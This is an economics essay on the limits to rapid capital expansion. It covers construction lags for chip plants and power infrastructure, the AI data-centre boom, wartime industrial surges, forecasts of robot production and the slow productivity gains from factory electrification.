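Rapid technical progress gives firms a reason to wait even without uncertainty. Suppose a durable robot costs $100,000 today and an equally good one will cost $70,000 next year. A firm that waits saves $30,000 on the price and $4,000 in interest, so it should buy now only if the robot would earn more than $34,000 in the coming year. If the price were steady, that threshold would be $4,000. The same reasoning applies if the price stays at $100,000 and next year's robot is better.

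AI chips can meet this high threshold while computing is scarce. A chip that earns back half its price in a year is worth buying even if its successor will be 30% cheaper. Because chips have short lives, a firm that buys too many is stuck with the excess for a few years, compared with decades for a firm that builds too many power stations. Technical progress should therefore delay investment in robots with a slow payback more than investment in chips.

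How long chips stay useful is uncertain. From January 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of technology, particularly in AI. In the same month, Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. Companies depreciate equipment by spreading its cost over its expected life, so servers that cost $60 billion reduce profits by $10 billion a year over six years, or $12 billion a year over five. Companies set these estimates themselves, and a longer one raises current profits, so the estimates are weak evidence of how long a chip will earn money.

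How long a firm keeps its chips depends largely on what is scarce. If chips are in short supply, the firm can keep earning money from old ones by using them for less demanding work. If electricity is scarce, it may scrap chips that still work because new ones would get more computation from the same power.

Demand is the other large uncertainty, and long-term contracts shift some of that risk from the supplier to the customer. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. A supplier with such a contract can build before it knows how large the whole market will be. But if OpenAI's sales fell far short, Amazon might not collect all the money. The contract also runs longer than the five years Amazon expects some of its servers to last, so Amazon may have to replace equipment before the contract ends.

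Fear of losing the market pushes companies to invest early. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. His reasoning matches the last column of the table, where a rival can take the market. It fits companies racing to build leading AI models better than a cement maker deciding whether to automate a kiln, because the cement maker's customers will probably still be there in two years.

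### Old plant built around people

Firms may keep their old factories running even after a better technology becomes affordable. The money spent building them is gone, so firms compare only the running cost of an old factory with the full cost of a new one.

Suppose a factory spends $50 on wages and $20 on materials for each unit it makes. Building another like it would add $25 per unit, for a total of $95. An automated factory costs $40 per unit to run and $40 to build, for a total of $80. A firm that needs extra capacity will choose automation, because $80 is less than $95. But the owner of the existing factory will keep it open, because running it costs only $70 per unit. Replacing it becomes worthwhile only when the full cost of the automated factory falls below $70.

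Cheaper automated goods would lower the price the old factory gets for its output. But automation might also lower wages. If the wage bill fell from $50 to $35 per unit, the old factory could run for $55 per unit and stay open longer. A low resale value also helps keep the old factory open, since an owner who would get little for a specialised plant loses little by keeping it.

A firm can convert its old factory instead of replacing it, but the layout can make conversion expensive. The aisles, workstations and safety systems suit the way people walk, reach and see. A fully automated line may need different floors, wiring and spacing, and the factory has to stop work during the conversion. Robots that could use the existing workstations would avoid some of this expense, but the old layout would still limit how fast the line can run.

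American structures depreciate at 2.4% a year, so half of a building's value remains after about 29 years. If owners replaced buildings only as they wore out, converting to automated factories would take decades. Output could grow much sooner, because firms can build automated factories while the old ones stay open. Old plants hold back that expansion mainly where they tie up something the new ones need, such as a grid connection or a site beside a port.

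## How long factories, chip plants and power supply take to build

A firm that builds an automated factory beside its old one still faces a construction lag, also called time to build. In the standard adjustment-cost model, there is no such lag, and a firm can get its machines in the same year if it pays enough. In practice, overtime can speed up construction, but builders can't install a turbine until the concrete under it has set.

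### Money spent before anything works

*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) includes construction time in a mathematical model of the whole economy. In the main version, a project takes four quarters to build, with 25% of its cost spent in each, and adds nothing to output until it is complete. A firm that starts more projects today therefore commits itself to more spending for the next three quarters, whatever happens to demand. Kydland and Prescott fitted the model to post-war American data and treated construction time as crucial for reproducing the economy's ups and downs.

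Later evidence supported the lag more than the model. Sumru Altug estimated a very similar model in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) and found that it left much of the variation in investment unexplained, for both structures and equipment. That dispute is about booms and recessions in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. In an economy that grows much faster, the lag also changes the growth rate.

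Suppose an economy's machines can produce new machines equal to 80% of the existing stock each year. Call this rate *r*, and ignore depreciation. If new machines start work immediately, the stock grows at 80% a year. With a lag of *τ* years, the machines that start work today came from the output of the smaller stock that existed *τ* years ago. In a stock growing steadily at rate *g*, that earlier stock was e^(−gτ) times today's, so *g* = *r*·e^(−gτ), or

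g·e^(gτ) = r

With *r* at 0.8 and a lag of one year, *g* is 0.49. An economy growing at that rate was 61% as large a year earlier, and 80% of 61% is 49%.

The lag slows the economy's growth rather than just delaying it by a year, because the lag recurs with every generation of machines used to make the next. The last two columns of the table show the same effect in two economies from earlier sections, which invest all their output and lose some capital to depreciation.

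| Lag | Growth, *r* = 0.8, no depreciation | Doubling time | Growth, capital-output ratio of 3, 5% depreciation | Growth, ratio of 1, 15% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.9 years | 28% | 85% |
| 6 months | 59% | 1.2 years | 24% | 59% |
| 1 year | 49% | 1.4 years | 22% | 47% |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.8 years | 18% | 35% |
| 5 years | 24% | 2.9 years | 13% | 21% |

A two-year lag cuts growth of 80% a year by more than half. In an economy whose capital reproduced at 3% a year, the same lag would lower growth only to about 2.8%, which is why it hardly shows in today's growth statistics. The lag matters a great deal to forecasts that output will double every year. Doubling at that rate requires machines that can make 69% of their own number each year if there is no lag, and 2.8 times their own number if the lag is two years.

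The lag in the formula starts when the economy uses resources, not when managers first discuss the project. If a plant takes two years to build and the firm spends evenly, the average dollar is spent only one year before the plant is finished, and growth in the first example is about 50% instead of 38%. Planning and permits tie up little money, so they have less effect on steady growth as long as firms can foresee their needs and apply early. When demand is unexpected, planning and permits delay the first response by their full length.

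### Construction times

The best-known figures for ordinary industrial buildings are old. Thomas Mayer surveyed American companies for a paper published in 1960 and found that projects took an average of 21 months from the decision to invest to completion, with larger projects weighted more heavily. In *The Facts about Time-to-Build* (2000), Petya Koeva of the International Monetary Fund found that a new plant took about two years to build in most industries. The two measures differ, but they give little sign that four decades of better technology made factories much quicker to build.

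Records for chip plants are better. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, used an industry database of about 635 plants that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days (just under 1.9 years) after construction started. Regional averages ranged from 584 days (1.6 years) in Japan to 781 days (2.1 years) in South-East Asia. Very large plants were not noticeably slower to build. China's 32 largest took 655 days on average, compared with 701 for all Chinese plants.

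The average time to build a chip plant in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new plants fell from 55 to 22. In China the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the number of new plants rose from 75 to 95. Frequent building may keep crews and suppliers in practice, but the two countries also built different kinds of plant, so the comparison is weak evidence for this. The averages for the 2010s are probably a little too low, because VerWey could count only plants that had begun production by December 2020, which leaves out slow projects from the end of the decade.

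VerWey's figures also leave out the permits and preparation that come before construction. In 2017 White House science advisers put permitting at 12 to 18 months for larger American chip plants, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Permits do not explain the whole gap between countries, though. *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives typical schedules from Exyte, a company that designs and builds these plants:

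| Location | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Taiwanese builders save eight months before construction and eleven during it. Part of the second saving comes from working around the clock, which American builders generally don't do. A company in a hurry could pay for night shifts, so some of the American lag is really an adjustment cost that owners have chosen not to pay. (Exyte's 13 months is well below the 642 days that VerWey found for Taiwan in the 2010s, probably because engineers still have to install and test the equipment once the building is ready.)

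Construction times vary more for power plants. For its 2023 forecasts, the US Energy Information Administration assumed that a large battery takes one year to build, a solar farm two, an efficient gas plant three and a nuclear reactor six. The nuclear figure was optimistic by recent American standards, since Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia took ten years, from 2013 to 2023.

New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. Developers spend most of that time choosing a route and getting permission to use it. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008, started construction in 2023 and planned to finish about three years later.

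### Order books and queues

A buyer may also wait years for equipment that takes far less time to make. The International Energy Agency (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, puts the average wait at two to three years for a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, and around five years for a gas turbine. The wait for a grid connection can be five to ten years.

| What a project needs | Typical wait | Main reason for the wait |
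|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | 1.6–2.1 years | Construction and installing equipment |
| Permits for a large American chip plant | 1–1.5 years | Official reviews |
| Transformer | 2–3 years | Manufacturers' order books |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | Manufacturers' order books |
| Transmission line | 4–8 years | Routes and permits |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years | Queues for studies and grid upgrades |

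Developers can wait for a building, electrical equipment and a grid connection at the same time. If the building takes two years, the transformer three and the grid connection seven, the site will open in seven years rather than twelve, and finishing the building sooner would not change that.

A backlog of orders also limits growth differently from a construction lag. Suppose turbine makers can produce 60 gigawatts (GW) of turbines a year and have orders for 300 GW. A new customer waits five years, even if each turbine takes only one year to make. Ordering earlier would move that customer up the queue but would not increase the number of turbines made. Until the makers expand, the stock of turbines grows by 60 GW a year, however profitable faster growth would be.

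Turbine makers therefore have to decide whether to build new factories, the same kind of irreversible investment that makes other firms wait. Many expanded during the American gas boom around 2000, and orders then collapsed. In 2025 orders rose by 70%, according to the IEA. A maker that doubles its capacity today will do well if the AI boom lasts ten years but badly if it lasts three.

### The data-centre boom as a test

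AI companies have tried to get around these limits by spending heavily. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January. By comparison, investment in the entire American energy sector was a little under $600 billion in 2024.

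Using satellite images, the IEA found that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in the 18 months before its April 2026 report, doubling about every 11 months. This seems hard to reconcile with the growth formula, because the IEA estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies can build even gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less.

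The formula does not apply to data centres yet because they do not reproduce themselves. Their builders buy steel, chips and turbines from an economy many times larger than the AI industry. If companies double their orders each year, completions can also double each year, with a two-year delay. This works only while those orders are small relative to what suppliers produce, which is no longer true for some components.

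Chip packaging, the final step that encloses a chip and connects it to power and other parts, held back production in 2025. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, then became the tighter limit. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. According to the IEA, memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. In the American machinery booms of the 2000s, by contrast, prices rose by at most 15%. A new memory plant takes about two years to start operating, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

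Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The four companies' $730 billion would buy 15 to 18 GW if they spent it all on advanced AI data centres, which cost $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including computing equipment. They spend some of it on other things, but other companies are buying as well. More spending would therefore reach the memory limit fairly soon, and part of the 84% increase already reflects higher prices rather than more computing.

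Power supply takes longer to build. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* identified 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 GW. That capacity is close to the United Kingdom's peak electricity demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak, according to the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney (2026) in *IEA: Surge in data-centre investment may overwhelm the world's grids*.

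Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned data center capacity to arrive as intended, with the rest late or never built, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). The obstacles Martucci lists include shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as well as local opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks that opposition, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, a figure the IEA repeats. This count is hard to interpret because a postponed project may still open and a developer who loses one site may build at another. China has also cancelled many projects, but because its leaders were worried about building too much.

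Company accounts show a smaller effect so far. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, about 3% of its budget, because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. However, spending forecasts are a weak guide to delays, because a company can pay for chips on time and still have no powered data centre to put them in.

In its November outlook, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, which Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, describes as double the current level. That is growth of about 16% a year from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The IEA's April projection was slightly lower, at 950 terawatt-hours, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling, or growing by about 25% a year. Their use grew by 50% in 2025, so the agency expects their growth to slow markedly.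 It thinks bottlenecks have made faster growth before 2030 less likely, but that investment in new supply could allow faster growth afterwards.

A slowdown in electricity use would mean a smaller slowdown in computing. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Companies have used much of the saving to run more demanding tasks, but each new gigawatt still powers far more computing than a gigawatt used to. Cement and steel factories have no comparable way to get more output from their power supply.

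### Paying to wait less

Companies can afford to pay a lot to get power sooner. The IEA calculates that an advanced AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $45 billion, and two thirds of that is computing equipment that loses a fifth of its value each year. If the finished site waits a year for power, the equipment loses about $6 billion in value, not counting lost sales.

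The cheapest way to shorten the wait for equipment is to order early. A company can reserve transformers and turbines before it has chosen a site, then send them wherever it gets a connection first. This is riskier because the company commits money before it knows how much computing customers will want. Early orders also lengthen the queue for other buyers. Grid operators have a similar problem when developers request larger connections than they will use at first, or apply in several places for one project, because engineers must then plan for demand that may never appear.

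Developers can avoid the grid queue by generating electricity on site. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. Residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. Using an existing building also saved time, but few empty factories are large enough and close enough to a gas supply.

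American developers have proposed 47 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres, according to the IEA's slides for *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). About a fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building by April. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. A site that relies on its own plant has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. At an assumed price of $2,500 per kilowatt, the generators for a one-gigawatt site would cost $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion. That is less than the $6 billion loss in the earlier example, so on-site gas is worth its price if it saves a year. But turbines are scarce, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is always faster while they remain so.

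Flexible demand needs less new grid equipment. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that agrees to use less power during the few hours when the grid is most strained can connect before the utility finishes upgrading the grid. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. They did not model limits on individual transmission lines, so some places may be able to connect much less.

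More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are stuck in grid connection queues, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and large users such as data centres, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. A data centre with a flexible connection has to leave some chips idle at times or install a large battery. A company training a model can pause for an hour with little disruption, but one that serves customers has to move their requests to another site or store enough power to keep running.

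## The fastest industrial expansions on record and the outlook for robots

Governments at war have come closest to removing money as a limit on industrial growth. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, so production multiplied by about 2.5 each year on average. Potter (2024) reports in *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* that the total weight of aircraft built rose 64-fold. Airframe makers employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943. Floor space for making aircraft engines grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet.

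These numbers were huge for the aircraft industry, but even including another 339,000 people who built engines, it employed only about 2% of American workers.

### Growth under sudden demand

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares how fast output of six products grew before and after a war raised demand for them. A yearly multiple of 2 means output doubles every year.

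| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Drones steered by live video, worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
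| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

American tank and aircraft makers expanded so quickly because the government placed enormous orders and stopped the production of private cars in early 1942, which freed the car plants for military work. Many workers were also available, since unemployment was still near 15% in 1940. Soviet tank makers had to move factories away from the advancing German army while they expanded. They converted tractor works and concentrated on a few simple designs.

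The American synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing. Japan cut off 97% of the country's natural rubber in early 1942, and the synthetic programme eventually had 51 plants, which cost about $700 million to build (Field, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, 2026). Companies shared their patents. Production of the main type rose from 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 by 1945 (ICIS, *History of the synthetic rubber industry*, 2008).

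Field argues that the synthetic rubber programme could have gone faster. Planners had settled its basic design by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, cancelled it three months later because he didn't want to pay for expensive plants without an emergency. In effect, he chose to wait before making an irreversible investment. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, construction had not begun on any plant for butadiene, the main ingredient, and the first one was finished only in April 1943.

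The choice of technology also affected the speed of the expansion. Three large plants that made butadiene from alcohol opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. Farm surpluses left over from the Depression made the alcohol cheap to divert. The three largest oil-based plants used untested processes, began production in 1944 and ran below capacity. By the end of June 1944, the alcohol plants had supplied three quarters of the country's butadiene, although oil was the cheaper raw material in the long run.

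The Ukraine cases involved much less conversion of civilian industry. Western governments ordered more shells but did not convert their car factories. Drone makers began in small workshops and reached more than 2 million units a year without waiting for purpose-built factories. The worldwide multiple of 1.32 looks low by comparison, probably because it includes a large existing market for civilian drones.

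### The fastest growth of whole economies

Whole economies can't draw on other industries as a single industry can, and their fastest recorded growth has been much slower. An engineer's online essay, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, cites South Korea's capital stock, which grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and China's electricity production, which grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, each would double in five to six years.

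The essay cites no sources, but official data support the Chinese figure. According to the National Bureau of Statistics, China generated about 2,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2004 and 3,280 in 2007, which gives the same 14.2% a year. The Korean figure depends more on how capital is defined. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young estimated that Korea's capital input outside farming grew by nearly 14% a year from 1966 to 1990. The essay's 13.2% is therefore believable, but it may not be the peak on every measure.

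South Korea started with little capital, borrowed technology from richer countries, and invested about a third of its output in the late 1970s. With 5% depreciation, that investment produces 13.2% growth only if the capital-output ratio is about 1.8. With a ratio of 3, the same investment would produce 6% growth. China's power companies built many standard coal plants with state backing, and they had no trouble finding customers because the country was short of electricity.

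The American war economy grew faster for a short time. Real GDP rose by about 19% in 1942, but much of that came from putting idle people and factories to work. According to Field, total factor productivity in manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1945, mainly because firms switched from goods they knew well to goods they had little experience making.

### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimated output in 2025 for five types of robot and calculated doubling times from growth since 2022.

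| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Newer data suggest slightly faster growth in robot arms. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). At 11% a year, installations would double in under seven years. Factories now use 5 million of these robots.

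Humanoid output has kept growing quickly in 2026. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), from the market research firm Counterpoint, reports that makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and forecasts more than 50,000 for the full year. That would be about three times the 16,000 that Counterpoint counted for 2025 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. At that rate, output doubles in a little over seven months. *Global humanoid robot shipments top 16,000 in 3Q26* (DIGITIMES, 2026) puts the total for the first nine months above 38,000, with over 16,000 in the third quarter.

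The exact number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is uncertain. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists one worldwide estimate of 19,100 and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

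Few of these machines do industrial work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Shops, theme parks and other public places drove the growth in the third quarter. Denain and Rivière had already called the humanoid trend anomalous for this reason. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable because buyers use those robots for inspection and security.

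### Applying wartime growth to robots

To estimate how robot makers would respond if their products suddenly became able to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière divided each product's yearly growth multiple after the shock by its multiple before. The ratio is about 2.2 for American fighter planes (2.8 divided by 1.25) and about 1.4 for Soviet tanks. They used 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and multiplied robots' current yearly growth multiples by these ratios. On this estimate, output of quadrupeds would double every five to eight months, and output of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

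The example assumes that the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when manufacturers would be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at an annual rate of 64,000, so output would need to double about every ten months to reach that level. Three years of wartime acceleration would then raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

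The method assumes that a shock multiplies the growth that came before it, and the six cases only loosely support this. Rubber's multiple rose by a factor of 4.65 and drones' by a factor of only 1.2, both outside the chosen range. A humanoid industry that already triples every year may also have less room to accelerate than a fighter industry that grew by 25%.

Wartime experience could easily make forecasts of robot production too optimistic. Governments could order factories to change what they made and promise to buy all of it, so owners had little reason to fear a collapse in demand. Conversion also moved existing capital from one use to another. If robot makers took over car plants today, the world would have fewer cars, and demand for cars would push up the price of the plants.

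But robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would spend more to remove each bottleneck. Wartime growth also stopped partly because governments had enough. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, by the spring of 1944 American factories were building more aircraft than the armed forces could use, and began to cut production. Denain and Rivière don't say whether past expansions overestimate or underestimate how fast robot production could grow. Greater demand seems more likely to make fast growth last longer than to make it start sooner, because the first new factories would still take months or years to open.

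### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière then checked what robot makers would need, starting with buildings. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They consider the plant a good comparison because assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid. If cost were not a constraint, a new Chinese factory would take six to nine months, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, it would take two years or more.

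Western firms could save time by retrofitting car plants, which takes six to 10 months. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to 10 months. Retrofitting saves little time in China, where building a new factory takes about as long.

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of floor space, less than the 175 million that the American aircraft industry occupied by the end of 1943. They estimate that building the factories would take about 40,000 workers and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

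This calculation relies heavily on one factory, RoboFab, owned by the American company Agility. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of the target, which would give it about the same output per square foot as a car plant. At RoboFab's current maximum of 500 a year, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 1.4 billion square feet.

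The supply of parts is a tighter limit. For each component, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly production by the number used in one robot. Camera makers produce 7 billion units a year, so cameras would hardly limit output. Torque sensors would limit humanoid output to 1.25 million a year, and servo motors would limit it to about 4.5 million.

The lowest limit on humanoid production comes from precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in this calculation uses six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often for the elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids.

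Even that assumes humanoid makers could buy every reducer in the world. In practice, they would compete with the makers of industrial arms and quadrupeds. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, though many warehouse jobs don't need such hands. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think that output will at least quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and that a shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

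### Three years after a demand shock

Building new factories and reducer plants would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of rapid growth. The estimates for humanoids are therefore lower than wartime growth alone would suggest.

| Yearly rate of output at the end of 2030 | Humanoids | Quadrupeds | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable | 1.5–3 million | 2–5 million | 100–200 million |
| Plausible if expansion goes well | 5–10 million | 8–15 million | 300–500 million |
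| Very difficult | Over 15 million | Over 20 million | 1 billion |

IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030 as the industry develops commercially. A shock would therefore raise output to several times that level. But the world has about 3.5 billion workers, so even 10 million humanoids a year would add only one robot annually for every 350 workers. A robot that worked day and night might do the job of several people, but humans would still do most physical work for some years.

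Todd (2025) reaches a far higher figure in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, arguing that manufacturers could make a billion robots a year within about five years by converting existing industry, especially car plants, because the robots would need a similar amount of material. His estimate differs mainly because it compares material rather than units. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so if each converted plant made about as many humanoids as it had cars, converting every car plant would yield about 80 or 90 million. A billion humanoids of the design that Denain and Rivière analysed would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production. Todd's figure would require much smaller factories per robot and a different kind of joint, or a parts industry that grew faster than any of the wartime ones.

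Costs would probably fall as output grew. Todd estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 to make and assumes that this cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, as the cost of solar energy did. Going from 16,000 robots a year to 10 million takes a little over nine doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $13,000. During a rapid expansion, shortages of reducers could keep prices well above that, even as assembly became cheaper.

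Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, without highly capable AI directing the work. They also mostly set aside robots that help build more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI-directed human workers to raise physical output before robots replace them. An AI system good enough to operate a general-purpose robot could probably also help design production lines and train staff, so Denain and Rivière's estimates may be too low, especially for the later years.

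## Intangible capital and the delay before productivity rises

American factories became less productive during the Second World War while they learned to make unfamiliar goods, and new equipment creates a similar problem in peacetime. Managers have to learn where to put a machine, who should run it, which jobs it makes unnecessary and what to do when it fails. This knowledge becomes part of the firm's intangible capital. This capital takes months or years of paid work to build, but accountants rarely record it as an asset.

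Suppose an insurer buys an AI system that reads a claim in one minute instead of an hour. If an employee then spends 40 minutes checking the answer, and the claim waits three days for a manager's signature, the firm saves about 20 minutes of work per claim and the customer gets paid no sooner. To save more, the firm has to decide which claims need no check, connect the system to its payment records and find other work for its staff.

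### Electric motors on the old shafts

In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and how leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

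American manufacturers brought in electricity in three ways, which overlapped for decades:

- With line-shaft drive, which probably began in 1883, a large motor replaced the steam engine and everything else stayed the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.
- With group drive, which spread from the 1890s, each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting.
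- With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. A few firms tried this before 1900, but engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

Replacing the steam engine saved little money. Fuel for generating power made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a typical product, and group drive usually cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so even the largest savings would have lowered total costs by less than 1%.

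Unit drive made a bigger difference because managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials then travelled shorter distances, overhead cranes could use the space that shafts and belts had filled, and roofs could be lighter. The motors were expensive because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group. But factories often produced 20% to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers, according to reports that an engineering professor summarised in 1901. The reports came from enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

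The economic historian Paul David made the case of factory electrification famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He emphasised how factory buildings changed. Owners had often stacked workshops on several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. Once wires carried the power, owners could build single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line. But a firm with a sound old building had little reason to abandon it, and many of the gains therefore came only when new factories were built.

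| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove machinery in US manufacturing |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| About 1920 | About half |
| 1929 | 78% |

These shares include motors that turned old shafts, so they overstate how many factories had changed their layout. They come from Devine and from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

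Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output grew by 64%, although hours worked fell by 5% and capital input rose by only 8%. Over the previous 40 years, output per unit of capital had fallen by half. In his 1990 article, David estimated that the spread of motors that drove machines directly could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity growth.

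### How much of the delay came from reorganisation

Almost 40 years passed between the first factory motor and the productivity surge, but firms spent only part of that time learning to use cheap electricity, because for much of it they had none. David writes that engineers had the main components of a universal supply system only around 1902 or 1903. The real price of electric power fell by just 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Measured from when a general supply became practical, the delay was closer to 20 years.

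Electrification was one of several changes that helped manufacturers in the 1920s. Paul David and Gavin Wright argued that wages rose after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave owners another reason to use machines to move materials. Electric motors made this easier, so it is hard to say how much of the productivity gain came from electrification and how much from higher wages.

Evidence from other countries is less favourable to the electrification story. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou (2014) compared the spread of electric power in several industrial economies and concluded that productivity did not generally follow the pattern the theory predicts. The American productivity surge may therefore have needed conditions that were missing elsewhere.

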